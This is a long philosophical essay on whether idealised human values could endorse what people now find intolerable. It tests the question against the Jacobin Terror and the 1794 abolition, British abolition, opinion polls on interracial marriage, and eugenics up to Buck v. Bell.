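# Could idealised human values endorse what we now find intolerable? The evidence of reform and revolution

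## What the question asks

Many ethical theories tie what is good to what people would want if they knew more, reasoned more carefully and were closer to the people they wish to be. Philosophers call this idealisation. John Stuart Mill used it in the nineteenth century when he proposed judging which of two things is better for a person by what people prefer once they know both. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the philosophers who later developed or endorsed accounts of this kind. All such theories face the difficulty that idealised people might approve of things that present people find intolerable. It is unclear whether that would show that present people are wrong or that the idealisation has failed. This matters in practice because political movements have claimed to know what people would want if they saw clearly,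 and in 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which a very powerful AI would act on what humanity's idealised wishes agree on.

Suppose a country has a procedure for working out what its citizens would think about a moral question after years of well-informed reflection. It has earned its reputation by correctly predicting, decades ahead, several changes of mind that people did not regret. Its operators now announce that, after such reflection, the citizens would approve of painlessly killing everyone who reaches seventy-five, willing or not. Nearly everyone who hears this is appalled.

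Perhaps the citizens are mistaken about killing the old, as many slaveholders were mistaken about slavery, and the procedure has revealed their mistake. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics*, a 2006 philosophy blog post, gives a reason to take this seriously. It argues that if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never be in error, moral progress would be impossible and reflection would have no point. Anyone who thinks earlier generations had something to learn should expect that the present one does too, and some of it will presumably be unwelcome.

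Or perhaps the procedure has gone wrong. Its forecast may be false, or it may accurately predict what people would say after a process that had changed them so badly, as brainwashing does, that their later opinion deserves no deference. Either is possible even if the procedure has a good record on milder questions. If an accountant's usually reliable software showed that a corner shop earned more last year than the whole national economy, she would suspect an error in the software rather than revise her view of the economy.

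The shock is no evidence for one of these readings over the other, because citizens would be just as horrified to hear a deep conviction contradicted whether it was true or false. Which reading is likelier depends on how often convictions of this kind are wrong and how often the procedure is. Suppose, for illustration, that the question has a right answer, that convictions this firm are wrong 2% of the time, that the procedure is wrong 10% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. When the conviction and the procedure conflict, exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that the procedure is wrong is proportional to 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, and the probability that the conviction is wrong is proportional to 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, which gives odds of more than five to one against the procedure. If the two error rates were swapped, the odds would be reversed, though the citizens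 would be just as horrified. Nobody has such figures for moral questions, and independence is a doubtful assumption, since the procedure starts from the citizens' own values.

If the citizens cannot follow the operators' reasons, that also does little to show whether the reasons are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future would come to agree about ethics, asks the reader to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest's bafflement would not be evidence against online privacy, but people are also baffled by bad arguments.

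### Extrapolated values and kinds of idealisation

The extrapolated values of a person or group are what they would value after a specified process of learning, reasoning and self-improvement. For example, a man might eat meat without worrying about it, but would think it wrong if he spent a year visiting slaughterhouses and reading the arguments on each side. Disapproval of eating meat is then one of his extrapolated values relative to that process. The process has to be specified because a different one might lead him to different values.

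Reflective endorsement is approval that survives informed and careful thought. A nurse who believes in telling patients the truth endorses honesty reflectively if she still believes in it after hearing the best case for kind lies and thinking it over. She has done the thinking herself, whereas the meat-eater's change of mind is someone else's prediction. Much of the trouble in the history of the subject comes from people treating predicted endorsement as actual endorsement.

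Thin idealisation improves only a person's information, reasoning and consistency. Sobel gives the examples of a man who has no wish to eat pineapple because he has never tasted it and does not know he would love it, and a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Their wishes would change if they were told the facts vividly enough.

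Thick idealisation also gives the person moral qualities, such as impartiality or compassion. A landlord might know exactly what eviction does to a family and evict them anyway. More information would not stop him. He would stop only if he were kinder, and thick idealisation would make him kinder.

The choice between thin and thick idealisation changes what a shocking verdict would mean. If the citizens in the example approve of the killings after a thin idealisation, one may suspect that they have become cleverer but not better. That suspicion is harder to maintain after a thick one. But the designer of a thick process has to decide which qualities count as improvements, and this answers part of the moral question in advance. For example, a designer who keeps adding compassion until the citizens stop approving of the killings has not learned from the procedure that killing is wrong.

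### What "intolerable" can mean

People call an outcome intolerable sometimes just because it is unfamiliar, sometimes because it disgusts them and sometimes because they condemn it on principle. These reactions often occur together, but they do not count equally against a verdict of idealised judgement.

Unfamiliarity carries the least weight, because a reaction that would fade with habit alone is little evidence about the thing that provoked it. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay against human cloning that followed the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, notes that people had become accustomed to in vitro fertilisation, embryo donation and surrogate pregnancy, and quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov saying that man gets used to everything. Kass means this as a warning. Habit also dulls people to real wrongs, so the fading of a reaction does not prove that the thing was harmless.

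Disgust is harder to classify, and Kass is its best-known defender. He concedes that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, though in his view not always for the better. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Few people could fully justify their horror at consensual father-daughter incest or at eating human flesh, and he does not think this makes the horror suspect. He says that cloning repels people because they feel that it violates things they rightly hold dear, not because it is strange. On his view, widespread horror is prima facie evidence of a violation, and the burden of argument falls entirely on those who would dismiss it. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, suppose that he would extend this to a range of technologies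 for enhancing human beings. If so, much of what future people might come to approve would be suspect from the start.

The obvious reply is that prejudice feels the same to the person who has it. A set of university course notes, *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, gives the example of people who still find it repugnant to kiss someone of another race. Kass's rule would have put the burden of proof on interracial couples wherever most people shared that feeling. *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and the Wisdom of Reflecting on Repugnance* quotes a passage from elsewhere in which Kass admits that first repugnances are hard to translate into sound moral arguments. It seems reasonable to treat disgust as a reason to examine a practice more closely, but not as sufficient reason to presume it wrong.

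A person condemns an outcome on principle when they object to something about it that would still be wrong if the outcome were familiar and disgusted nobody. The objection to killing people at seventy-five is that it takes the lives of people who want to go on living, and this would hold even if the clinics were pleasant and the custom a thousand years old. Unlike a feeling of disgust, such an objection can be checked by asking whether it rests on a false belief and whether the objector applies it to other cases. It can still be mistaken, since opponents of interracial marriage also cited principles. The puzzle is serious when an outcome is intolerable in this sense, because a theory could still be right if it implied only that wiser people would have odd tastes.

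### Whether endorsement makes a thing good

Suppose the forecast is accurate and the citizens would approve. Whether the killings would then be good depends on what moral claims are about.

The 'moral realism' that matters to the puzzle is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone would think on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) defines the view more loosely, as holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought as a further commitment that only some accounts include. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains this independence with a diamond, which would be made of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise, whereas its value of $1,000 would rise if everyone thought it was worth more. For the realist, the wrongness of killing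 the old is like the diamond's being made of carbon. Facts that do not depend on our minds are exactly the ones we can all be mistaken about, as the entry points out, so the wish for an objective morality conflicts with the wish for guaranteed access to it. Wiser people are less likely to be mistaken about such facts, but they still can be.

So for a realist, endorsement on reflection is at best evidence, and how good the evidence is depends on whether reflection tends to find the moral truth. Some realists are optimistic that it does, and *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes the thesis that rational and informed people would come to agree in their moral judgements. Sharon Street, by contrast, argues that if evolution shaped our moral attitudes for survival and reproduction, any match between them and independent moral truths would be a remarkable coincidence, and careful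 reflection that starts from those attitudes may only make the errors more consistent. Realists answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that evolution presumably also shaped the capacities people use for abstract physics and mathematics, and nobody distrusts those subjects for that reason. Forethought adds that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird. If so, a realist should expect a reliable procedure to produce a shocking verdict now and then, though an unreliable one would too.

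According to idealising subjectivism, what an idealised version of you would value determines what you should value. A thing is good, relative to you, because your idealised self approves of it, whereas a realist thinks your idealised self approves of it because it sees that the thing is good. Sobel makes the point about well-being, writing that the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for a person. He thinks that his defence of idealisation also extends to reasons for action. A subjectivist who takes this view of morality cannot say that the killings would be bad for the citizens to choose even though the citizens would approve of them after the correct idealisation. The view also changes the meaning of the calculation with error rates. The right answer is whatever the correct idealisation produces, so the procedure can fail only by misreporting that outcome or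 by running the wrong idealisation.

The remaining questions are therefore which idealisation to choose and whether a subjectivist can justify idealising at all. David Enoch, the chief critic on this point, uses the example of a watch. People change its battery because there is a correct time, which a working watch tracks better. If the watch's reading determined the time, nobody would have that reason to change the battery. Subjectivists say that desires make things good, so Enoch asks why they should prefer improved desires to the ones people have. He suspects that they idealise to patch a theory that would otherwise give unacceptable answers.

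Sobel replies that the idealisation does track something independent, namely what each option would be like to live through. He compares it to a fair test of which ice cream a person likes best. Testers can cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order without knowing which flavour ought to win. A desire based on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not a desire for that object. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch's answer to Sobel, returns to the complaint that philosophers who build moral facts out of human responses rarely count all actual responses.

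Sobel's reply looks sound for thin idealisation, but it is much less clear that it covers the thick kind. The landlord already knows what eviction is like, and making him compassionate does not obviously give him a more accurate picture of it. A subjectivist who builds in compassion to keep horrors out of the results needs some other reason for including it. The most natural reason is that compassionate people judge better, but that sounds like realism.

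Forethought raises a related difficulty. The idea that there is one objectively correct way to idealise people is in tension with the doubts about objective correctness that draw people to subjectivism. But if each person's own preferences about how to reflect determine the process, people will make different choices about how to resolve inconsistencies, how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple theories, and how far the process may move from its starting point. They may therefore end up with different values.

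This gives the citizens' horror a role it lacked before. A citizen can say that she doesn't accept as her own the results of any process that ends in the killings, and that may fairly describe what she cares about. But if she may reject every process whose result she dislikes, her present attitudes are again beyond correction, which is the problem idealisation was supposed to solve.

### What historical cases can contribute

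The invented country shows how the readings differ, but whoever invents it also decides how reliable everyone in it is. In history, real people changed their values, or claimed to act on the better judgement of others, and later generations judged them. Michael Smith, a philosopher cited in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement over time, and that this is good inductive evidence for moral realism. His argument depends on how the agreement came about. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. But as Forethought points out, the revelation came after intense pressure from the US federal government. A survey of opinion before and after would show only that values had changed. The fuller record shows who pressed whom, what people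 knew at the time and whether those harmed by the change had any say. It can also show what people did once they were free to disagree with those who had spoken for them, although the values that prevailed also shaped the people who judged these events later.

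## The French Revolution: virtue, the general will and the Terror, 1762–1794

The French Revolution began in 1789, and by 1793 France was a republic at war with most of Europe. The Jacobins, members of a network of radical political clubs, came to dominate the National Convention, the elected assembly that governed the country. They claimed to act on what the people really willed, although many people opposed them. In the first week of February 1794 the Convention abolished slavery in the French colonies, a reform that almost everyone now endorses. That same week, the deputies applauded Maximilien Robespierre, the best-known Jacobin, when he defended killings that almost everyone now condemns, arguing that a republic in revolution needed terror as well as virtue.

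### Rousseau's general will

The Jacobins took much of their language from the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who died eleven years before the Revolution. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he asked how people could live under laws and still obey only themselves. He answered that legitimate law expresses the general will, which each citizen has as a member of the community. In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he distinguished it from the will of all, which is the sum of what people want for themselves. Suppose a hundred villagers vote on a new road and each wants it to pass his own door. Their conflicting wishes about the route cancel out, leaving the wish for a road, which they all share.

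Rousseau held that the general will is always right but that people often fail to see it. His idea resembles the later one of extrapolated values, because the general will is what citizens would want if they had adequate information (a thin idealisation) and attended to the common interest rather than their own (a thick one). He thought a vote could reveal it if citizens were well informed, each thought for himself and no large faction had formed. In the chapter *Voting*, he says that each voter gives an opinion on whether a proposed law agrees with the general will. On this view, a citizen who loses the vote was mistaken about what he really wills, and would have been less free if he had won.

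The mathematician Condorcet, who later sat in the Convention, worked out in 1785 when it makes sense to defer to a majority in this way. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, it is right only about 2% of the time. If they all copy one leader, the majority is as reliable as he is. Rousseau had stated a similar limit less precisely. He wrote that his argument assumes the majority still has all the qualities of the general will, and that when it does not, nobody is free whichever side he takes.

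Rousseau's most notorious phrase is about a person who enjoys the rights of a citizen but refuses the duties. The community may compel him to obey the general will, which Rousseau says means only that he "will be forced to be free", because a law binding on everyone protects each citizen from depending on any other person. A landowner who has to pay his taxes, for example, lives under the same law that stops a stronger neighbour from ruling him. But an official could also use the phrase to tell a man resisting arrest that he is getting what he really wants, which is why Isaiah Berlin later attacked it. G. D. H. Cole, introducing *The Social Contract*, defends the idea that the state can side with a person's rational "real will" against his selfish one. But he adds that the general will requires the community to have willed what is done, so a government that does what is best for people without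 asking them has not carried out the general will.

### How the Jacobins came to speak for the people

In December 1792, while the Convention was trying the deposed king, Louis XVI, his lawyers suggested that the people should judge him in a referendum. Robespierre attacked the idea as a plot to save the king. *Robespierre's Second Speech (28 December 1792)* explains that the Jacobins feared a referendum would undermine the Convention's position as the embodiment of the people's will. Rousseau, however, had argued that nobody could represent the people's sovereignty.

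A private note of 1793, usually attributed to Robespierre and reproduced by Alpha History, begins "There must be one will", which must be either republican or royalist, and adds that a republican will requires republican ministers, newspapers and deputies. Rousseau's citizens discover the general will by voting, whereas the note's writer already knows what it is and wants to choose the people who will express it. In June 1793 an armed crowd in Paris made the Convention arrest the leaders of the Girondins, the Jacobins' main rivals. Voters approved a new constitution that summer, but the Convention put off applying it until there was peace, so the Jacobins did not have to face an election.

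The Law of Suspects, passed on 17 September 1793, ordered the arrest of people who need not have committed any crime. They included anyone whose associations, comments or writings showed support for tyranny or for federalism, the cause of the provincial cities in revolt against Paris. They also included anyone refused a certificate of patriotism, and former nobles and their close relatives who had not "constantly demonstrated their devotion to the Revolution". *The Law of Suspects*, an entry in Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, an online archive of revolutionary documents, describes the aim as removing internal enemies from the citizenry, where they might subvert the general will. The historian Timothy Tackett, cited in *Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*, a University of Trieste reader on the death toll, estimates that at least 300,000 suspects were in prison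 or under guard at home at the height of the Terror.

### Two days in February 1794

Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, revolted in 1791. Two years later French commissioners there, who needed soldiers against the British and the Spanish, proclaimed the enslaved people free. The news met suspicion and even hostility in the Convention, according to Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Decree of the National Convention of 4 February 1794, Abolishing Slavery*. Then three deputies arrived from the colony, one black, one white and one of mixed race, and on 4 February the white deputy, Dufay, argued for emancipation.

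*Accolades fraternelles et vive émotion lors de la promulgation du décret d'abolition* (1962), the parliamentary record of what followed, catalogued under the deputies Cambon and Vadier, shows how quickly the Convention acted. The deputy Levasseur asked it to abolish slavery out of fidelity to the Declaration of the Rights of Man, not in a burst of enthusiasm. Delacroix said that posterity would reproach the deputies for having forgotten the slaves when they wrote the constitution, and asked the president not to let the Convention dishonour itself by discussing the matter any longer. The deputies rose and abolished slavery by acclamation, and made all men living in the colonies French citizens, whatever their colour. Georges Danton said that until then they had decreed liberty selfishly, for themselves alone, and that future generations would find their glory in the decree. He also announced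 that England was finished. The decree did help win the rebels over to the French side.

Delacroix and Danton correctly predicted what people would think later, but they also had reasons that did not depend on the prediction. The deputies already professed that all men were free and equal, and they only had to be consistent to extend this to the colonies. Rousseau had written that the words "slave" and "right" contradict each other. Above all, the enslaved people had shown by fighting what they wanted, and representatives of the colony were in the room, so nobody had to infer their wishes from a theory of their better selves.

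Robespierre spoke the next day, if the usual date of 5 February is correct. *On Political Morality* gives that date, but the title of the printed *Report upon the principles of political morality* has the 18th of Pluviôse, which was 6 February. The speech, which also circulates as *On the Moral and Political Principles of Domestic Policy*, opens with an appeal to an eternal justice whose laws are engraved in the hearts of all men, "even the slave who forgets them and the tyrant ...". So Robespierre thought that even those who fought the Revolution recognised, deep down, what it stood for.

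Robespierre defined virtue as love of one's country and its laws, which involves preferring the public interest to one's own. He argued that a popular government relies on virtue in peacetime and on both virtue and terror during a revolution. He called terror "nothing other than justice, prompt, severe, inflexible". He thought the people were virtuous by nature, but this did not protect individuals who disagreed with him, because he also said that "the only citizens in the Republic are the republicans" and regarded royalists and conspirators as strangers or enemies. His ally Saint-Just, in *Report On the Incarcerated*, likewise wanted the sovereignty of the people "purged" of aristocrats. If anyone who opposes the supposed will of the people no longer counts as one of them, opposition can never show that the people do not will it.

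Robespierre left little room for other kinds of evidence either. He warned of false revolutionaries who opposed energetic measures and, if they failed to block them, exaggerated them, so both caution and zeal could look like treason. He wanted the representatives to watch every official, but the only check he could name on the representatives was their own virtue. He was probably sincere. He said he did not want to justify any excess. In *On the Principles of Political Morality*, a translation printed in Philadelphia in 1794, he threatened death to anyone who turned the weapons of liberty against patriots, but he proposed no way for people to prove they were patriots.

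### The law of 22 Prairial and the number of dead

On 10 June 1794, Robespierre and his allies obtained a law that removed most of the remaining protections at the Revolutionary Tribunal. Under the text reproduced in Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *The Law of 22 Prairial Year II (10 June 1794)*, the enemies of the people now included anyone who had tried to spread discouragement, mislead opinion or corrupt the public conscience, and the only penalty was death. Jurors could convict on "moral" proof without hearing witnesses, guided by consciences "enlightened by love of the Patrie". The law gave slandered patriots sworn patriots to defend them but denied counsel to conspirators, although only a fair trial could have shown which the accused was. The socialist historian Jaurès wrote in *Socialist History of the French Revolution* that the crimes were so vague that they threatened every man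 in France, revolutionary or not. According to *The Law of 22 Prairial*, a study of why the governing Committee of Public Safety wanted such a law, the tribunal condemned about 1,400 people to death in the next seven weeks.

The usual figures for the Terror as a whole come from Greer's *Incidence of the Terror during the French Revolution* (1935). Greer counted 16,594 death sentences passed by courts and military commissions. He estimated that another 10,000 to 12,000 people were killed without trial and that a similar number died in prison, for a total of 35,000 to 40,000 deaths. Only about 8% of those condemned were nobles and about 6.5% were clergy, while almost 60% were peasants or workers.

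Greer's total largely leaves out the Vendée, the region of western France where a royalist and Catholic uprising became a civil war. The historian Jacques Hussenet and his team estimate that about 170,000 of its inhabitants died, along with some 30,000 republican soldiers. These figures include deaths in battle as well as massacres, so it would be misleading to treat them all as executions, or to leave out the villagers whom republican columns killed after the main rebel army had lost. Patrice Gueniffey, another historian in the Trieste reader, includes the western wars and puts the whole toll at 200,000 to 300,000, about 1% of the population.

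### Ideology or war

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British parliament, had warned of something like this in 1790, before the war and the republic. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* he argued that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better when they draw on institutions and habits that many generations have tested. Reformers who swept these away in the name of abstract rights would destroy the affections that make people obey laws willingly. They would then have to rely on force, and Burke saw "nothing but the gallows" at the end of every vista in their academy. He also predicted that a popular general would become master of France, as Napoleon did nine years later.

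Burke made his prediction before the war began, so it is some evidence that the revolutionaries' ideas mattered. François Furet argued in the 1970s that the Terror grew out of the revolutionary belief in a single popular will. An older school, represented by Albert Soboul, explained it mainly by the dangers facing the republic. The best evidence for Furet's view is the timing. The editors of *On Political Morality* note that by February 1794 the government had largely put down the internal revolts and the threat of invasion had receded. The law of 22 Prairial came four months later. If fear of defeat had driven the Terror, one would expect the courts to become milder as the danger passed.

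The other side can point to where the killing took place and who was killed. Tackett finds that areas touched by the Vendée and federalist revolts had by far the most executions. Six departments had none, and well over a third had fewer than ten, although the same doctrine and laws applied to all of them. About three-quarters of those condemned had taken up arms against the republic. Greer found that one decree of March 1793, which outlawed armed rebels, led to more executions than all the regime's other laws combined. The danger was also less clearly over in June 1794 than it looks in retrospect, since the French did not win the decisive battle of Fleurus until two weeks after the law of 22 Prairial.

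Several recent historians reject the choice. Jean-Clément Martin denies that there was ever a system of Terror, and compares the treatment of peasants in western France with the English treatment of the Irish. In his view, threatened states of any ideology are brutal towards distant populations they do not value. Michel Biard and Marisa Linton argue that circumstances did not force the revolutionaries to use terror, and that the Jacobins were not a model for twentieth-century totalitarian regimes. They add that revolutionaries who used terror to defend the Revolution's moral gains in an important sense lost those gains anyway.

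War and civil war seem to explain most of the deaths. They explain much less about why the courts lost their safeguards after the worst danger had passed, or why spreading discouragement became a capital crime. Those changes probably owed a good deal to the belief that the people had a single will. Even so, the theory may have come partly after the fact. Robespierre told the Convention in February 1794 that love of the good and the country's needs had guided it until then, rather than "a correct theory".

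Condorcet's life counts against Burke's explanation. He trusted reason at least as much as the Jacobins did, and he had campaigned against colonial slavery since before the Revolution. But he opposed the death penalty, voted against executing the king, and drafted a constitution under which local assemblies of citizens could have challenged laws. In July 1793, after he criticised the Jacobins' constitution, the Convention ordered his arrest. He hid in Paris for more than eight months and wrote a history of the human mind, which predicted that knowledge would keep improving human life, that slavery would end, and that men and women would become equal. He was still in hiding when the Convention abolished slavery, as he had long urged. He left his refuge in March 1794, and within days he was arrested and died in a cell, of uncertain causes. So a person could argue from universal rights to the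 freedom of the slaves without also endorsing the Terror. Condorcet still regarded his opponents as part of the people, and he wanted them to be able to object.

### Whether the Terror survived reflection

On 27 July 1794, or 9 Thermidor, the Convention turned on Robespierre, and he went to the guillotine the next day. Within a week it repealed the law of 22 Prairial. Over the following months, many deputies who had voted for the Terror or helped run it denounced it. Their reversal counts against the idea that the killings expressed values the revolutionaries would have held on reflection.

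However, their change of mind is weaker evidence than it may appear. Martin argues that the victors of Thermidor blamed everything on Robespierre to justify their coup. Some had a great deal to hide. Joseph Fouché, for example, had overseen mass shootings in Lyon before he helped bring Robespierre down. Such men may have condemned the killings to avoid punishment rather than because they had reflected on them.

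Objections made while Robespierre was alive are better evidence. Many people thought in February that the Terror had already achieved its goals, according to the introduction to *Report on the Principles of Political Morality*. *Debate on the Law of 22 Prairial*, from Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, includes an account of a stormy meeting of the governing committees, weeks before Thermidor, at which members attacked and disowned the law. This account deserves some caution because it would have suited committee members who later wanted to clear themselves.

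But the Terror may never have had much reflective endorsement to lose. The Jacobins claimed that the people's better judgement was on their side, but people who faced death for spreading discouragement could not safely say what was wrong with the policy, and its supporters could not find out how many others had doubts. Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* that fear and flattery turn votes into acclamation and end deliberation. By his test, the Convention's support for the Terror did not reveal the general will.

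The Convention passed the abolition decree by acclamation too, and that decree did not last either. Eight years later Napoleon resolved to enslave the colonial population again, according to the Schomburg Center's record of the decree. If a later reversal were enough to discredit a policy, it would discredit abolition along with the Terror. But Napoleon did not consult the people he meant to enslave, and he needed an army to impose his decision. In Saint-Domingue the people there defeated that army, and in 1804 they declared the independence of Haiti.

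## Two reforms that later generations judged differently: abolition and eugenics

In 1787 British merchants ran one of the largest slave trades in the world, and few people in Britain objected to it. Within fifty years Parliament had abolished the trade and then slavery in most of the empire. In 1883 the British scientist Francis Galton coined the word eugenics for his plan to improve human heredity, and within fifty years it too had won over many educated people and changed the law in several countries. Almost everyone now approves of abolition and condemns eugenics, or at least the compulsory sterilisation that governments carried out in its name.

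### British abolition, 1787–1833

The campaign began on 22 May 1787, when twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. British ships were carrying tens of thousands of captive Africans across the Atlantic every year, but few people in Britain had seen inside one. Thomas Clarkson, a 27-year-old founder of the society, went to Bristol and Liverpool to question sailors. He came back with handcuffs, thumbscrews and a tool that crews used to force open the mouths of captives who refused to eat. He also collected records showing that the trade killed British sailors at a high rate, which gave the campaign an argument for people who did not care what happened to Africans.

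In 1788 abolitionists published a plan of the *Brooks*, a slave ship from Liverpool. Parliament had just limited how many captives a ship could carry, based on its tonnage, and the plan showed how tightly the permitted 454 people would have to lie. The ship had earlier carried more than 600. The potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", and people wore it on bracelets and hairpins. The plan gave people new information, while the medallion appealed to a belief that most Christians already professed but had not applied to Africans.

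Knowing the facts about the slave trade did not always turn people against it. John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s and knew first-hand what happened below deck, but he later wrote that he had felt no scruple about the trade while he was in it. He became a clergyman, and in 1788, more than thirty years after he left the sea, he published a pamphlet that condemned the trade and confessed his shame. He had known the relevant facts all along, but they came to matter more to him, perhaps because of his religion and perhaps because other people had begun to say in public that the trade was wrong. A thin idealisation might therefore not have made the young captain an abolitionist.

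In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, though few of them could vote. The petitions came from small parishes such as West Calder in Scotland as well as from the manufacturing towns. That April the House of Commons resolved to end the trade gradually, by 1 January 1796. The House of Lords postponed the question to hear witnesses, and the trade went on for another fifteen years.

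Many opponents of abolition condemned it on principle. James Boswell, the biographer of Samuel Johnson, wrote in 1791 that abolition would be "robbery to an innumerable class of our fellow-subjects". He also called it "extreme cruelty" to Africans, because he believed that the slave trade saved many of them from massacre or from worse slavery at home. Boswell therefore found abolition intolerable in the same sense that people now find slavery intolerable. Describing a slave ship to him would not have refuted his charge of robbery, which rested on a view about property. But Africans could answer his charge of cruelty, since it depended on a belief about what was good for them.

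Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom in 1766, published his life story in 1789 and travelled round Britain selling it. It went through nine editions before he died. In 1831 Mary Prince, who had been born into slavery in Bermuda, used her dictated account to reply to people in England who thought slaves were content. "All slaves want to be free," she said. That December, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica, led by a Baptist deacon called Samuel Sharpe, stopped work and demanded wages. The strike became a revolt, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. After this it was much harder to claim that enslaved people accepted slavery. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes their resistance central to her analysis of abolition.

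The Commons voted to ban the slave trade in 1807 by 283 to 16, after rejecting a similar bill in 1791 by 163 to 88. Historians disagree about how far moral conviction produced this result. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that the slave economy was still growing in 1807, so abolition went against Britain's economic interests. If Williams were right, the vote would be weak evidence of what people come to value on reflection. Drescher's figures are a serious problem for Williams's account, but self-interest did help abolition in other ways. In 1806, for example, abolitionists won a ban on much of the trade by presenting it as a measure against France, with which Britain was at war.

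The 1807 Act did not free people who were already enslaved. The next national society, founded in 1823, asked only for better treatment and gradual emancipation, but by the early 1830s many campaigners wanted slavery to end at once. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833. It took effect a year later and covered about 800,000 people, but it did not apply in the territories of the East India Company. Most of those it freed had to keep working unpaid for their former owners for up to 45 hours a week until this "apprenticeship" ended in 1838.

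Parliament paid British slave owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, whereas the French Convention had offered owners nothing when it abolished slavery in 1794. The people they had enslaved in the British colonies received nothing. In effect, Parliament accepted Boswell's charge that abolition robbed the owners. Supporters could defend the payment as necessary to get the Act passed, but many people who now celebrate abolition are appalled by this part of it.

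### Approval of interracial marriage since 1958

Nobody polled the British about slavery, so we cannot know how many people changed their minds and how many opponents of abolition died. American opinion about marriage between Black and white people is much better documented. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4% of American adults approved of such marriages in 1958 and 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court made them legal throughout the country in *Loving v. Virginia*. Approval first passed half in 1997, at 64%, and was 94% by July 2021.

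The arrival of more tolerant generations cannot explain all of this. In 1991, 64% of adults under thirty approved, and every older group had a lower approval rate. In 2021, 91% of adults aged fifty or over approved, and all of them had been at least about twenty in 1991. Immigration and deaths may account for part of the difference, and some people may have changed only what they told pollsters, but a great many must have changed their minds as adults.

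The polls do not show why attitudes to interracial marriage changed. People may have thought about the arguments, got to know a mixed couple, or merely grown used to the idea. But most people approved two generations after nearly everyone had condemned it in 1958, so the number of people who find something intolerable is weak evidence that it is wrong. Approval also depended on who was asked. In 1968, 56% of non-white adults already approved, compared with 17% of white adults, and a majority of white adults did not approve until 1997.

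In *Loving*, the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's Racial Integrity Act. The state's governor had signed it on 20 March 1924, the same day as a law for sterilising people in state institutions. Supporters of eugenics had promoted both laws.

### Eugenics as a reform

Galton drew on the theory of natural selection, which his cousin Charles Darwin had published in 1859. Paul (2001) explains in *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics* that eugenicists feared that medicine, sanitation and charity were keeping alive people who would once have died young, and that the least capable had the largest families. They reasoned that if ability and character were inborn, each generation would be worse than the last.

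Galton was more interested in persuading talented people to have children than in stopping others. He proposed dowries for gifted young women and cheap houses for promising couples, and neither measure required anyone to be sterilised. He thought eugenics would have to become a new religion, and predicted that the people it produced would be as superior to those of his own day as pedigree dogs were to strays.

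Eugenics attracted people who thought science could improve society. Time's *Cursed by Eugenics* names George Bernard Shaw, John Maynard Keynes, Theodore Roosevelt and the young Winston Churchill among its champions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) adds Margaret Sanger, the American birth control campaigner, and says that many of the scientists and officials who took up Galton's ideas were seemingly well-intended. Cavaliere's *The problem with reproductive freedom. Procreation beyond procreators’ interests* (2019) reports that some socialist parties made eugenics part of their plans for a welfare state, and that the movement's history also includes ante-natal clinics and free school meals.

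Galton was a serious scientist. History News Network notes that modern statistics grew partly out of his work on heredity, though he was willing to use loose data rather than none. But good intentions coexisted with open prejudice in the eugenics movement. American eugenicists worried that Catholic immigrants from Italy and Ireland were having more children than white Protestants, and Calvin Coolidge, then vice-president, declared that "Nordics" deteriorated when they mixed with other races.

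### *Buck v. Bell* and the number of people sterilised

Carrie Buck was eighteen when a Virginia court heard her case in 1924. She and her mother were inmates of the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, and she had recently given birth to a daughter outside marriage. A new state law allowed the colony's superintendent to sterilise inmates with supposedly hereditary insanity or "imbecility" if he thought it best for them and for society. The colony chose Buck to test whether the courts would uphold the law.

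Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Buck v. Bell*, in which eight of the nine justices allowed Buck's sterilisation. He was satisfied with the procedure because it gave inmates notice, a guardian, a hearing and a right of appeal. He deferred to the legislature and the lower court on the facts, writing that the justices could not say that the grounds for sterilising Buck did not exist, "and, if they exist, they justify the result".

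Holmes argued that the public welfare sometimes requires the best citizens to give their lives, as in war, so it would be strange if the state could not ask a lesser sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes, and concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, gave no reasons. Holmes later told a friend that the decision had given him pleasure.

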